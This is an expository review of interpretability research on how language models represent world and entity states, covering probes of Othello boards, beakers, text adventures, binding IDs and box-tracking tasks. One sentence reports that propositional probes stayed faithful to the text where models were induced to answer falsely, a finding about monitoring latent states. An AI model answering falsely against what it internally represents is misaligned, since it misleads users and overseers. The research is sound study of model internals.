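Shai and colleagues did not study board games, so applying their work to Othello is an inference. The moves of a game fully determine the board, so an ideal tracker gives probability 1 to a single board. That belief is the product of 64 separate beliefs, each certain about one square. Because no uncertainty is left to correlate across squares, storing them separately loses no information.

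Othello's squares cannot be updated separately, because whether a move on C5 flips the disc on D5 depends on what E5 holds. The squares are therefore not conditionally independent in the sense of the theorem, and the belief about the board remains a product of beliefs about each square only when there is no uncertainty. If an activation leaves the owner of E5 uncertain, a move on C5 can make the owner of D5 uncertain too, and the two are then correlated. OthelloGPT is not an ideal tracker, particularly in its early layers, so it may have some correlations that are missed when each square is read separately. Decoders that enforce consistency are meant to handle the contradictions that result.

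Poker is a harder case even for an ideal tracker. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) contrasts OthelloGPT's board with the belief about hidden hands needed to predict poker records. A card in one hand cannot be in another, so beliefs about the hands depend on each other, as they do for the boxes in the ball example.

The term "tensor product" can be confusing here because Shai and colleagues use it for the joint representation, which multiplies the beliefs about all 64 squares into a table with $3^{64}$ entries, one for each board. The tensor product probe of Lee and colleagues instead adds up 64 small products, one per square. Its size grows with the number of squares times the number of values, so it is factored. If the square vectors are perpendicular, each square gets its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, as in Shai and colleagues' hypothesis. The square vectors that Lee and colleagues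 recovered overlap, because 64 vectors with fewer than 64 numbers each can't all be perpendicular.

### From small processes to large models

A second reason to store parts separately is to generalise to unseen combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study linear readouts that are trained on some combinations of concepts and must work on all of them. They also require every predicted probability to stay the same when the readout is retrained on another suitable set of combinations. For concepts with two values each, they prove that a representation can meet both requirements only if it is a sum of one vector per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts. Real models are unlikely to meet the second requirement exactly. They found partial factoring in the image models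 CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

Shai and colleagues expect large language models to be under extreme pressure to factor, because no model has enough dimensions for a joint representation of everything in its training data. They argue for this but do not measure it. However, the data may not divide into parts that exist side by side. For example, a text comes from a novel or a manual, and a record in MetaOthello's mixtures comes from one game or the other. Ray and colleagues show that such alternatives require a different geometry, in which the belief for each source shrinks towards zero as evidence against that source grows. In a small transformer trained on two alternative Mess3 sources, a linear map recovered this geometry with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network.

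In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief triangles and similar shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B. For 5 of 13 candidate groups of features, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least some samples. None of three random groups did so. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. It concerns beliefs about single variables, not whether a model stores several variables separately.

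He also trained a small transformer on five processes much like those of Shai and colleagues, and reports that the processes shared directions. But his plots show the main axes of variation in all the activations together, and such axes can mix two perpendicular subspaces, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

The most direct test on pretrained language models is *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), which follows variables that change independently within a text. The models' representations of joint states were additive, as a factored code requires, but the variables' subspaces were not perpendicular and contained information about one another. In such a model, a probe can still read each variable separately, but editing one variable may also change the reading of another.

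## How are the states of entities read from a text?

A text has no fixed parts like the squares of a board, so a probe has to find an entity before it can read the entity's state. The 2021 design by Li, Nye and Andreas finds an entity through the words that mention it. A later design reads properties from single words and then determines which entity each property belongs to.

### Reading one proposition

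Li, Nye and Andreas took their notion of a state from linguistics. At any point, a text is compatible with many situations, and each new sentence rules some of them out. A proposition is true if it holds in all the situations that remain, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. If a text says that the only thing in a chest is an old key, it is true that the chest contains the key, false that it contains an apple, and unknown whether someone has eaten the apple.

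The probe has three parts. The first, the proposition embedder, turns a proposition into a vector. It writes the proposition as a sentence, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", runs the sentence through the language model under study, and averages the activations. The second, the localizer, selects words in the text, usually those that mention the entity, and averages their activations. For a relation between two entities, it uses the mentions of both.

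The classifier then compares the two vectors. If $e$ is the embedded proposition and $z$ is the average from the text, the score for each answer $a$ (true, false or unknown) is

$$\text{score}_a = e^\top W_a\, z + b_a$$

where the table $W_a$ and the number $b_a$ are learned. The answer with the highest score wins. The same three tables serve for every proposition, so a new object needs no new weights, only a sentence to embed and some words to read.

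The embedder contributes a lot to the probe's accuracy, which fell from 75.0% to 45.7% per beaker when the researchers replaced the sentences with a plain numerical code for each beaker's position, colours and amounts. The probe apparently works well because the model encodes the sentence "the third beaker has 2 blue" much as it encodes a third beaker that has come to hold 2 blue.

### Beakers and text adventures

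The researchers probed two language models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million parameters). Each has an encoder, which turns the input into activations, and a decoder, which writes the output. The researchers first trained the models to continue the texts of each task, then froze them and probed the encoders.

One task, Alchemy, involves seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text starts with a list of their contents ("the first beaker has 2 green" and so on), followed by instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix. The list and the instructions determine the final contents, so none are unknown. The classifier is also simpler, and picks the most likely contents for each beaker.

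For Alchemy, the localizer selects activations only from the opening list, although the probe must predict what the beakers hold at the end. This is possible because attention in these encoders runs in both directions, unlike in OthelloGPT, where the activation at move 5 cannot depend on move 20. If the list gives the third beaker 4 blue and a later sentence drains 2 from it, the activation at the early word "blue" can reflect the later change.

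The other task uses TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The probe reads properties, such as whether a door is locked, and relations, such as whether a key is in a drawer. Its localizer averages over every mention of an entity.

Some facts in these games are unknown because the player has not yet explored everything. The game engine has a list of all the true facts, but no record of which ones a reader could infer. Li, Nye and Andreas therefore trained another copy of BART to list true and false facts from transcripts, and labelled facts "unknown" when its predictions were uncertain. The "unknown" labels depend partly on the predictions of this second network.

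### How much the probe recovers

The table shows the percentage of entities for which the probe got every proposition right and the percentage of texts for which it got the whole state right. In TextWorld, a pair of entities also counts as an entity if the propositions are about a relation between the two.

| | Alchemy, per beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, per entity | TextWorld, whole state |
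|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5, not trained on the task | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Baseline: nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Baseline: most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The whole-state scores are much lower than the per-entity scores because a single wrong beaker makes the whole state wrong. But the per-entity baselines are also high. Assuming that every beaker still holds what it held at the start gives 62.7%, and a probe on a network with random weights gets 64.9%, only about 11 points below the probe on T5. In TextWorld, the lead over the best baseline is 15 points. Most of the gain comes from general pretraining, since T5 did nearly as well per entity without any training on the tasks.

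An error analysis of BART shows where the Alchemy probe falls short. It was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers whose contents had not changed and 44.6% of those whose contents had. According to the no-change baseline, about 63% of beakers end as they began. The two groups therefore contribute

$$0.63 \times 0.867 + 0.37 \times 0.554 \approx 0.54 + 0.21$$

to the overall accuracy of 75%. More than two thirds of the correct answers concern beakers that the probe could have read off the opening list. This agrees with a later criticism by Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who found, as *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) recounts, that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

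The probe's 55% accuracy on changed beakers is the more interesting figure, because the no-change baseline gets none of them right. But the probe's mistakes suggest that even that figure may overstate what it reads. Every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial contents (37% of mistakes) or "empty" (63%). A probe that could tell only whether an instruction had affected a beaker, and guessed "empty" whenever one had, would make similar mistakes. Errors also rose from 11.3% of beakers after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

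The activations may contain some of the missing information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations, and it got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. With a randomly weighted encoder, the decoder got no whole states right. But as with the nonlinear Othello probes, a decoder this powerful may compute part of the state itself rather than read it from the activations.

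In TextWorld, the probe made almost no mistakes about whether something was open or eaten, and it misclassified 1.2% of propositions about what is in what. Directions between rooms were the hardest, with an error rate of 11.8%, although the layout was the same in every game. The text often gives a direction only indirectly, through a command to go east followed much later by the name of a room.

### Which words carry the state

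To find out where the encoders store a beaker's state, the researchers trained a separate probe on each word of the opening list. Slides by Andreas (2021) give the scores. The probe on the word for the beaker's colour was the most accurate, at 74.3% in one network and 67.9% in the other, followed by the probe on the word for the amount. Probes on the words that describe the next beaker were between 32% and 45% accurate, and the lower figure is no better than guessing the most common state.

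In TextWorld, information about an entity's state is hardly confined to the mentions of that entity. The researchers redirected the localizer to the mentions of another, randomly chosen entity, so that it read, for example, the state of the chest from the words "old key". T5's accuracy per entity dropped only from 94.6% to 93.2%, so the mentions in a game transcript evidently contain much information about the rest of the game. Using only an entity's last mention gave 58.6% of whole states correct, compared with 53.8% for the average of all its mentions.

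A probe can read a relation between two entities from mentions of either one. The probe on T5 recovered all the relations in a text 55.5% of the time from mentions of one entity, such as the key, and 54.4% of the time from mentions of both.

### Emptying a second beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the decoder uses this information. They wrote two texts with the same opening list but a different final instruction, each emptying a different beaker. They ran the encoder on both texts, then replaced the first text's activations at the description of the beaker emptied in the second text with the second text's activations at the same place. If the activations carry the state, the decoder should now treat both beakers as empty and write no instruction to pour from, drain or mix either one.

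T5's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers 37.9% of the time before the edit and 75.4% after it. For BART, the share rose from 20.4% to 57.7%. (These experiments used artificial instructions, to make the continuations easy to check.)

The edit replaced everything the encoder had stored at those words, without using the probe. It therefore shows that the decoder uses something there, but not that it uses the directions the probe found. The decoder might also respond to a simpler fact than emptiness. In these texts, the empty beaker is also the one that an instruction has just dealt with, so a decoder that avoids such beakers would produce the same result.

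*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated the predictions of models of this kind instead of probing them, and reached the more negative conclusion that the models either do not capture the state of the world or do not use it. The two findings are compatible if the models hold a rough version of the state that influences what they write but does not make their writing reliable.

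### Tags for people and their properties

Suppose a text says that Carol works as a secretary and Samuel as a cleaner. Probes might find both names and both jobs in the activations without showing who has which job. This is the binding problem again, in ordinary text. It is harder in most current language models because they process text in one direction only. The activation at "Carol" is already fixed when the model reaches "secretary", so the model cannot add the job there.

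Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this with something like matching tags, which they call binding IDs. The model adds one vector to the activations of the first person and of that person's property, and a different vector for the second pair:

$$h_{\text{Carol}} = f(\text{Carol}) + b_1, \qquad h_{\text{secretary}} = g(\text{secretary}) + b'_1$$

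$$h_{\text{Samuel}} = f(\text{Samuel}) + b_2, \qquad h_{\text{cleaner}} = g(\text{cleaner}) + b'_2$$

$f$ and $g$ give the part that depends on the word, and the $b$ vectors are the tags. To answer a question about Carol, the model selects the property whose tag matches hers. Addition is enough here because each word has its own activation, which keeps the four sums separate, whereas Smolensky's scheme needs multiplication because it adds all the pairs into one total.

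Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with texts that place two people in the capitals of two countries. They could not isolate the tags, but they estimated the difference between $b_1$ and $b_2$ by averaging over 500 texts with different names, which cancelled out the words' own contributions. Adding this difference to the first person's name and subtracting it from the second person's should swap their tags, and the model should then give each person the other's city. The table shows how often the model's answer still matched the original text.

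| Edit | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing because the second swap undoes the first. If the edits were only damaging the activations, two would do more harm than one. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

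The tags are not just the positions of the words. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information so that the model would process the two names as if they had traded places, its answers hardly changed. The tags also work across tasks. When the tags in texts about three people were replaced with tags from texts about coloured shapes, the model's accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the same task and 33% for guessing. Replacement tags worked better in larger models. However, the paper also describes a question-answering task in which the model binds properties in another way.

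### From tagged words to propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read the states of entities from a text. Each of their test texts gives the country, job and favourite food of two people. There are 60 possible names, 16 countries, 14 jobs and 41 foods, which allow about 127 billion different descriptions. The probe needs only 131 directions for the words, one for each name, country, job and food, and a way to compare tags.

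There are four word probes, for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each examines every token in the text and reports either an entry from its list or nothing. For an activation $h$, a probe with directions $u_i$ and threshold $\theta$ gives

$$P(h) = \begin{cases} \text{the entry } i \text{ with the largest } u_i \cdot h & \text{if that product exceeds } \theta \\ \text{nothing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

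The direction for "secretary" is the average activation at tokens that carry this meaning, minus the average for all jobs. The researchers estimated which activations most affected the answers of their model, Tulu-2-13b. These were usually at the word itself, in the middle layers, so the researchers read layer 20 of 40.

Comparing tags is harder, because a name's tag and a job's tag can match without being the same vector. The researchers assumed that some table of weights $H$ makes the product $b^\top H\, b'$ large for matching tags and small for others, and they got the model to reveal it. They took a text in which two people live in two countries and moved each pair of tags to its midpoint. The model could no longer distinguish the people by their tags, so it gave the right country a probability of one half on average. Next they considered small nudges, adding a vector $x$ to one name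 and subtracting it from the other, and doing the same to the countries with a vector $y$. Let $F(x, y)$ be the average probability of the right answer after the nudges. Then, for small nudges,

$$F(x, y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^\top H\, y$$

If only the names differ, they have nothing to match, so $F$ stays at one half. $F$ rises only when $x$ and $y$ together form matching tags. The table $H$ is therefore the mixed second derivative of $F$ with respect to $x$ and $y$.

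A singular value decomposition of $H$ ranks directions by how strongly they affect binding. The researchers kept the top 50 of 5,120, and call the space they span the binding subspace. The similarity between two tokens $s$ and $t$ is then

$$d(s, t) = h_s^\top U S^2 U^\top h_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ holds their strengths. In other words, the probe projects both activations onto the subspace, stretches the projections according to $S$, and takes their dot product. It uses activations from layer 15 for this step.

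The subspace also controls the model's answers. When the researchers swapped two names' components within it, the model swapped the two people's countries. This worked in texts with three people, even though the researchers had computed the subspace from texts with two.

### A two-person example

For the text "Carol works as secretary. Samuel works as cleaner.", the name probe outputs Carol at the first word, Samuel at the fifth, and nothing elsewhere. The job probe outputs secretary at the end of the first sentence and cleaner at the end of the second. The country and food probes output nothing.

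Now suppose that the binding subspace had only two dimensions instead of 50, and that the stretched projections were

$$\text{Carol } (2, 1), \quad \text{Samuel } (-2, 1), \quad \text{secretary } (1.5, 0.5), \quad \text{cleaner } (-1, 1)$$

The dot products give the similarities:

| | Carol | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Cleaner | −2 + 1 = −1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

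For each job, the probe picks the name with the highest similarity, which matches secretary to Carol and cleaner to Samuel. Because "secretary" and "cleaner" both come from the list of jobs, the relation must be "works as", and the probe outputs WorksAs(Carol, secretary) and WorksAs(Samuel, cleaner).

The rule chooses a name for each job separately, so it can give both jobs to Carol. If the first number for cleaner were 0.5 instead of −1, cleaner would have a similarity of 2 with Carol and 0 with Samuel, and Samuel would have no job.

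### Templates, stories and Spanish

Feng and colleagues trained the probe on texts that follow a fixed template. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite test texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. For comparison, they also asked the model itself about each person. The table gives two scores. Exact match is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct propositions and no others. The Jaccard index is the number of correct propositions in the output divided by the number that appear in either the output or the true list. If the only error is one food assigned to the wrong person, the index is 5/7, or 0.71.

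| Texts | Probe, exact match | Probe, Jaccard | Asking the model, exact match | Asking the model, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

On the stories and translations, finding the words seems to be a bigger problem than matching them. In Spanish, the food probe found the right two foods in 58% of texts, and the job probe found the right two jobs in 74%. If the four word probes made their mistakes independently, even perfect matching would give an exact-match score of only about 0.35.

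The matching step is nevertheless essential. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one of the same size lowered the Jaccard index on templates to 0.33, which is the score for attaching half of the six properties to the wrong person. A standard method that learns a subspace from examples of successful swaps scored hardly better, at 0.35.

It is slightly uncertain how far the probe generalises from templates alone. According to one appendix of the paper, the researchers set the word probes' thresholds on further template texts, but according to another, they used samples of the stories and translations.

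The probe picks up the order of the words as well as their meaning. In one test, each text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probe got both countries right in 44% of these texts, compared with 25% for matching at random and 0% for matching by order alone. In most of the failures, it assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised the score to 76%. Some of the errors may come from the model's own representation, because the model's answers also became unreliable when the researchers asked it about some texts with an unusual order.

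In several settings designed to make the model answer falsely, the decoded propositions stayed more faithful to the text than its answers did.

### Longer lists

Two people are an easy case. With three, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swaps between them worked. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied much longer lists and found that models rely on more than one kind of tag.

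Their method makes each possible mechanism produce a different answer. Suppose the model is given a text in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is asked what Tim loves. Just before the model retrieves the answer, the researchers replace its activation at the last token with one from another text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The model will answer "jam" if the activation encodes "the second person", "ale" if it encodes "Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

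In lists of 20 groups, each linking three entities instead of two, position determined the answer for groups near the beginning and end. In the middle, position determined only about 20% of answers, and the model often chose a neighbouring group instead. The other two mechanisms had much of the influence on those answers. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A probe that matches entities by a single set of tags may therefore lose accuracy in long texts, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test propositional probes.

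### A cell for each entity and relation

Propositional probes infer the relation from the type of property, so a country always means "lives in". This fails if a text says that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Both are cities, and both belong to Jose. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that models keep track of the relation as well as the entity, in an arrangement like a table:

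| | First relation: born in | Second relation: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| First entity: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second entity: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Each cell has one number for the entity and one for the relation, assigned in the order the text introduces them. Berlin is in cell (2, 2). A binding ID, by contrast, marks only which pair a word belongs to.

The researchers generated texts with three entities and four relations, which make twelve cells, and had another model rewrite them as short narratives. They fitted a linear regression to predict the entity's number and the relation's number from the activation at the property's word, such as "Berlin", in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The fit was nearly perfect with only two to five dimensions of the activation. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along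 the other.

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked them analogy questions such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" On their account, the model takes the relation number from Perm and the entity number from Jose, then looks up cell (2, 2). When the researchers shifted the relation number at the word in Perm's place, the original answer's score fell and the score of the next relation's answer rose. Moving activations along random directions had little effect.

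In a simple text, the cell numbers rise with the position of the words, so a regression could succeed by using position alone. To test this, the researchers removed some properties of the second and third entities in one set of texts and shuffled the order of the properties in another. A regression fitted on the original texts still predicted the original cell numbers with an R² of about 0.8, so the relation number reflects more than word order. The evidence about the entity number is weaker because the entities still appeared in the same order.

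They also argue that the grids for different topics are shifted copies of one another. A regression fitted on texts about one topic often did badly on another, but it improved when they added a correction to the activations. However, they define the correction as a separate average for each cell, so applying it requires already knowing the cell. This makes the improvement much less surprising than it would be with a single shift for the whole grid.

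*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan et al., 2026) reads relations from pairs of entities instead. The probe maps each entity to a point. The distance between two points indicates how closely the entities are related, and the direction from one to the other gives the type of relation, such as "left of" or "mother of". In Llama-3.1-8B, the distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances, and the relation types scored 0.5 to 0.7. Both scores fell as texts described more entities. The probe cannot represent some relations exactly. For example, adding the directions for "mother" and "father" in either order leads to the same point, even though a father's mother and a mother's father are different people.

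Related entities tend to appear close together in the descriptions, so a probe could measure distance in the text instead of distance in the structure. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore added a final question that names all the entities again in a fixed order, and took the entities' activations from that question. By that point the model has also processed the whole description, as BART and T5 have at every word.

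The texts in these binding experiments state facts that never change, and they include the word for each property. A propositional probe can find "secretary" because that word is in the text and can carry a tag. If a chest holds only a key and someone takes it out, the chest becomes empty without the word "empty" appearing in the text, so the probe has no token to read that state from.

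## Does a language model hold the state of every entity at once?

After each move, a single activation in OthelloGPT contains the whole board. A language model reading a story could keep a similar record of every entity and update it with each sentence, or it could work out one entity's state only when a question requires it. Both methods can produce correct answers, so Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the activations to find out which one models use, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

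### Seven boxes and a hundred objects

In a task adapted from Kim and Schuster, seven numbered boxes hold objects from a list of 100. Each text describes the boxes' initial contents and then gives up to 12 operations, which put a new object into a box, remove an object, or move one between boxes. In one example, Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 holds a peach, Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, and the other four boxes hold one object each. The operations put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

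Tang and colleagues trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the final "the", with one probe per object in each set. For the example, the correct answers include these:

| Probe | Question | Peach | Clock | Jar | Hat (never mentioned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is it in? | Box 1 | Box 2 | none | none |
| Local | Is it in the box in question? | yes | no | no | no |
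| Mention | Does the text name it? | yes | yes | yes | no |

Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "none". The researchers therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. On these objects, the global probes on CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing among eight answers. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the activation encodes which objects appeared, but little about where most of them are. The global probes also did badly on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

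Even the global probes' small success does not require a record of the other boxes. If the mentioned objects are spread evenly over the eight answers, a probe that can read only what is in the box in question could assign those objects to that box, answer "none" for the rest, and be right a quarter of the time.

But the local probes' 90% is also less impressive than it looks. The example mentions nine objects, which makes 7 × 9 = 63 pairs of a box and an object. The object is in the box in only 8 of these pairs, so always answering "no" would score 55/63, or 87%. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the pairs in which the object was in the box, and 57% of their "yes" answers were right. Answering "yes" for every pair in the example would give a precision of about 13%.

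Another difficulty is that the models often failed the task. The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples. On such prompts, CodeLlama-13B listed a non-empty box's exact contents at most 29% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on how many operations affected the box. A model that cannot do the task may have no accurate record for a probe to find. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B scored between 57% and 91%, so global probes on those prompts would be a fairer test.

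### Looking for earlier updates

The model might update a box's contents at each operation that mentions the box, then retrieve the latest version when asked about it. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on activations at the box numbers in the operations, using only the network's last layer. For example, if Box 1 already holds a peach, then after "Put the watch into Box 1" a probe should be able to read both objects from the activation at "1".

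| Model and position | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box numbers in operations | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box numbers in operations | 85% | 51% | 15% |

Accuracy is almost as high at the operations as at the final "the", but precision is far lower. The probes at the operations may be detecting little more than which objects the text has mentioned.

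The model might instead apply the operations one after another across its layers at the final "the". In the example, Box 1 first holds a peach, then a peach and a watch, and finally all three objects. If the layers worked through these states in order, probes for the earlier states should do best in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues tested this on texts that the models had answered correctly. Probes for earlier states were less accurate than probes for the final state, and both kinds did best at around the same layers. They expected this pattern if the model combines all the relevant operations in parallel, since the earlier states share some objects with the final one.

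### Retrieval, and a tag for removal

The researchers then traced how CodeLlama-13B retrieves an object that an operation has put into a box. They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from a text about other objects, and selected the heads that most affected the answer. While the model reads the operation, some heads link the object to the box number. When the model reads the question, other heads attend from the box number there to earlier mentions of that number and pass on the object's place in the order of the text. A last group of heads uses this to find the object's word and raise its score. The model retrieves objects from the initial descriptions in much the same way, and the method resembles retrieval with binding IDs.

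Removal needs a further mechanism, because the removed object's name is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that adding a "remove" operation raised the scores of most mentioned objects but raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though less far, when it was removed from a different box than the one in the question.

This suggested that the model gives a removed object a tag that suppresses it everywhere. Probes at the object's word and at the box number in an operation could each detect whether the operation had removed the object. The researchers erased this information by deleting the probes' directions from the activations. Erasing it at the object's word, in early layers, made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model apparently marks an object as removed without using information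 about which box it came from.

In the original task this shortcut is harmless because no object is in two boxes at once. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where the shortcut should fail. They then erased the tag in the texts where the model had wrongly left the object out. The repair rates are for the best single layer.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
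|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two pills are the clearest case. In the hat example, a reader might reasonably assume that the writer had given the wrong box number and meant to remove the hat anyway. The peach example also requires the model to put two operations in order, which erasing a tag cannot do. Llama-3.1-70B almost always got this order right, so a permanent, global tag cannot be its whole method. (Its 50% repair rate in that row comes from only a few failures.)

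### Interventions on swaps

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, also found that models work out an entity's state only when asked about it. In their texts, three boxes hold one object each, and one instruction swaps the contents of two boxes. They copied the activation at the full stop after the swap from one text into another and asked about each box. If the full stop held an updated record, the answers for all the boxes should have shifted, but the edit clearly affected the answer for only one. Copying the activation at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for every box, but the limited effect at the full stop is better evidence because the model must have the answer by the colon under either account.

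Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave Gemma-4-26B texts in which two swaps move objects between locations. They replaced the activations at the words of the second swap with those from a text with a different first swap. The second swap had the same wording in both texts, so the activations could differ only because of what came before.

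The researchers then asked about objects whose final locations differed between the two texts. The model gave the location from the other text in 28% to 59% of cases, 8 to 40 percentage points more than after a sham edit that restored the original activations. It still reported the first swap correctly every time. The activations at the words of the second swap therefore depend on the first swap before any question appears. They may hold a partly updated state, or only a trace of the first swap that the model uses later. The experiment covers one model and short histories.

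### Why boards and boxes might differ

The difference from Othello may come from what the network has to predict. OthelloGPT must predict a legal move after every move, and any square might matter for that prediction. The answer to a question about Box 1 depends only on Box 1, and the words before the question rarely depend on where everything is. Keeping all seven boxes up to date in one activation would help the model little, since attention can retrieve the information from the earlier text when needed.

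Researchers have not tested this explanation directly, and the existing evidence is mixed. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) fine-tuned a network trained on Othello moves to output the board. It often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. This fits the idea that prediction determines what a network represents, although fine-tuning measures what a network readily learns to output, not what a probe can read from it. However, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* argues that networks trained to predict the next token also represent information that matters only for later tokens.

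Networks trained on permutations are another contrast. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects. Linear probes could read the resulting order from the activation at the last reshuffling. The networks did not get there one step at a time, however. Their activations fit a method that combines neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combines the results:

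$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Each layer can double the number of reshufflings covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 ($2^7 = 128$). Some of the networks first computed whether the order was an even or odd number of swaps away from the original, then worked out the rest by this doubling.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently mainly because the box texts contain the answer words and the operations name the objects they affect. A model can find "watch" next to "Box 1", whereas a reshuffling specifies only which positions change places. Oh and Demberg's results count somewhat against this explanation, because their swap instruction names two boxes and no objects, yet the models still seemed to apply it only when they reached the question. With only one swap to apply, though, a model may gain little by updating early.

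The training objective is another possible reason. The permutation networks had to output the full order after every reshuffling, much as OthelloGPT must predict a move at every turn. Training the same small network on several versions of the box task could separate the two explanations. The versions would differ in whether the network must give a full inventory after every operation or only the contents of one box at the end, and in whether the operations name the objects. If the training objective matters, global probes should work better on the networks that had to give inventories.

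### Where the probes looked

A failed global probe at the final "the" shows only that a linear probe cannot recover the full state from that position. Tang and colleagues also tried the other words of the question and the full stop after the last operation. They report that "the" worked best but give no figures for the other positions.

Their search of the operations leaves a larger gap. They searched the last layer because probes at the final "the" did best in the late layers. But the removal information at the box numbers was clearest around layers 5 to 10, so the contents of a box might also be easier to read there. They partly covered this gap by training probes at the box numbers in CodeLlama-13B to classify each object mentioned so far as in a given box, no longer in it, or never in it. The probes were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing.

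All these probes were linear and used fixed box numbers as labels. Such a probe can miss information that different labels would reveal, as happened with black and white labels in Othello. Each probe also read only one position at a time, but the state might be spread over many. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, found that separate readings after each sentence of bAbI stories located fewer than half of the objects, while a decoder that combined the sentences located 98%.

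## How do many separate readings become one consistent state?

A factored probe can read almost every variable correctly and still get many whole states wrong. Lee and colleagues report that their probes classify 99% of Othello squares correctly, averaged over the board, but a board is fully right only if all 64 squares are. If a mistake on one square made a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the share of fully correct boards would be

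$$0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$$

For Karvonen's best chess probes, which were right on 99.6% of squares, the same calculation gives $0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$.

### When mistakes come together

The share of boards that a probe reads entirely correctly depends on how its mistakes are distributed. A probe that is 99% accurate per square makes 64 mistakes on 100 boards of 64 squares. If each mistake falls on a different board, only 36 boards are entirely correct, but if all 64 fall on the same board, 99 are. Accuracy per square is the same in both cases, so it cannot replace a direct count of entirely correct boards.

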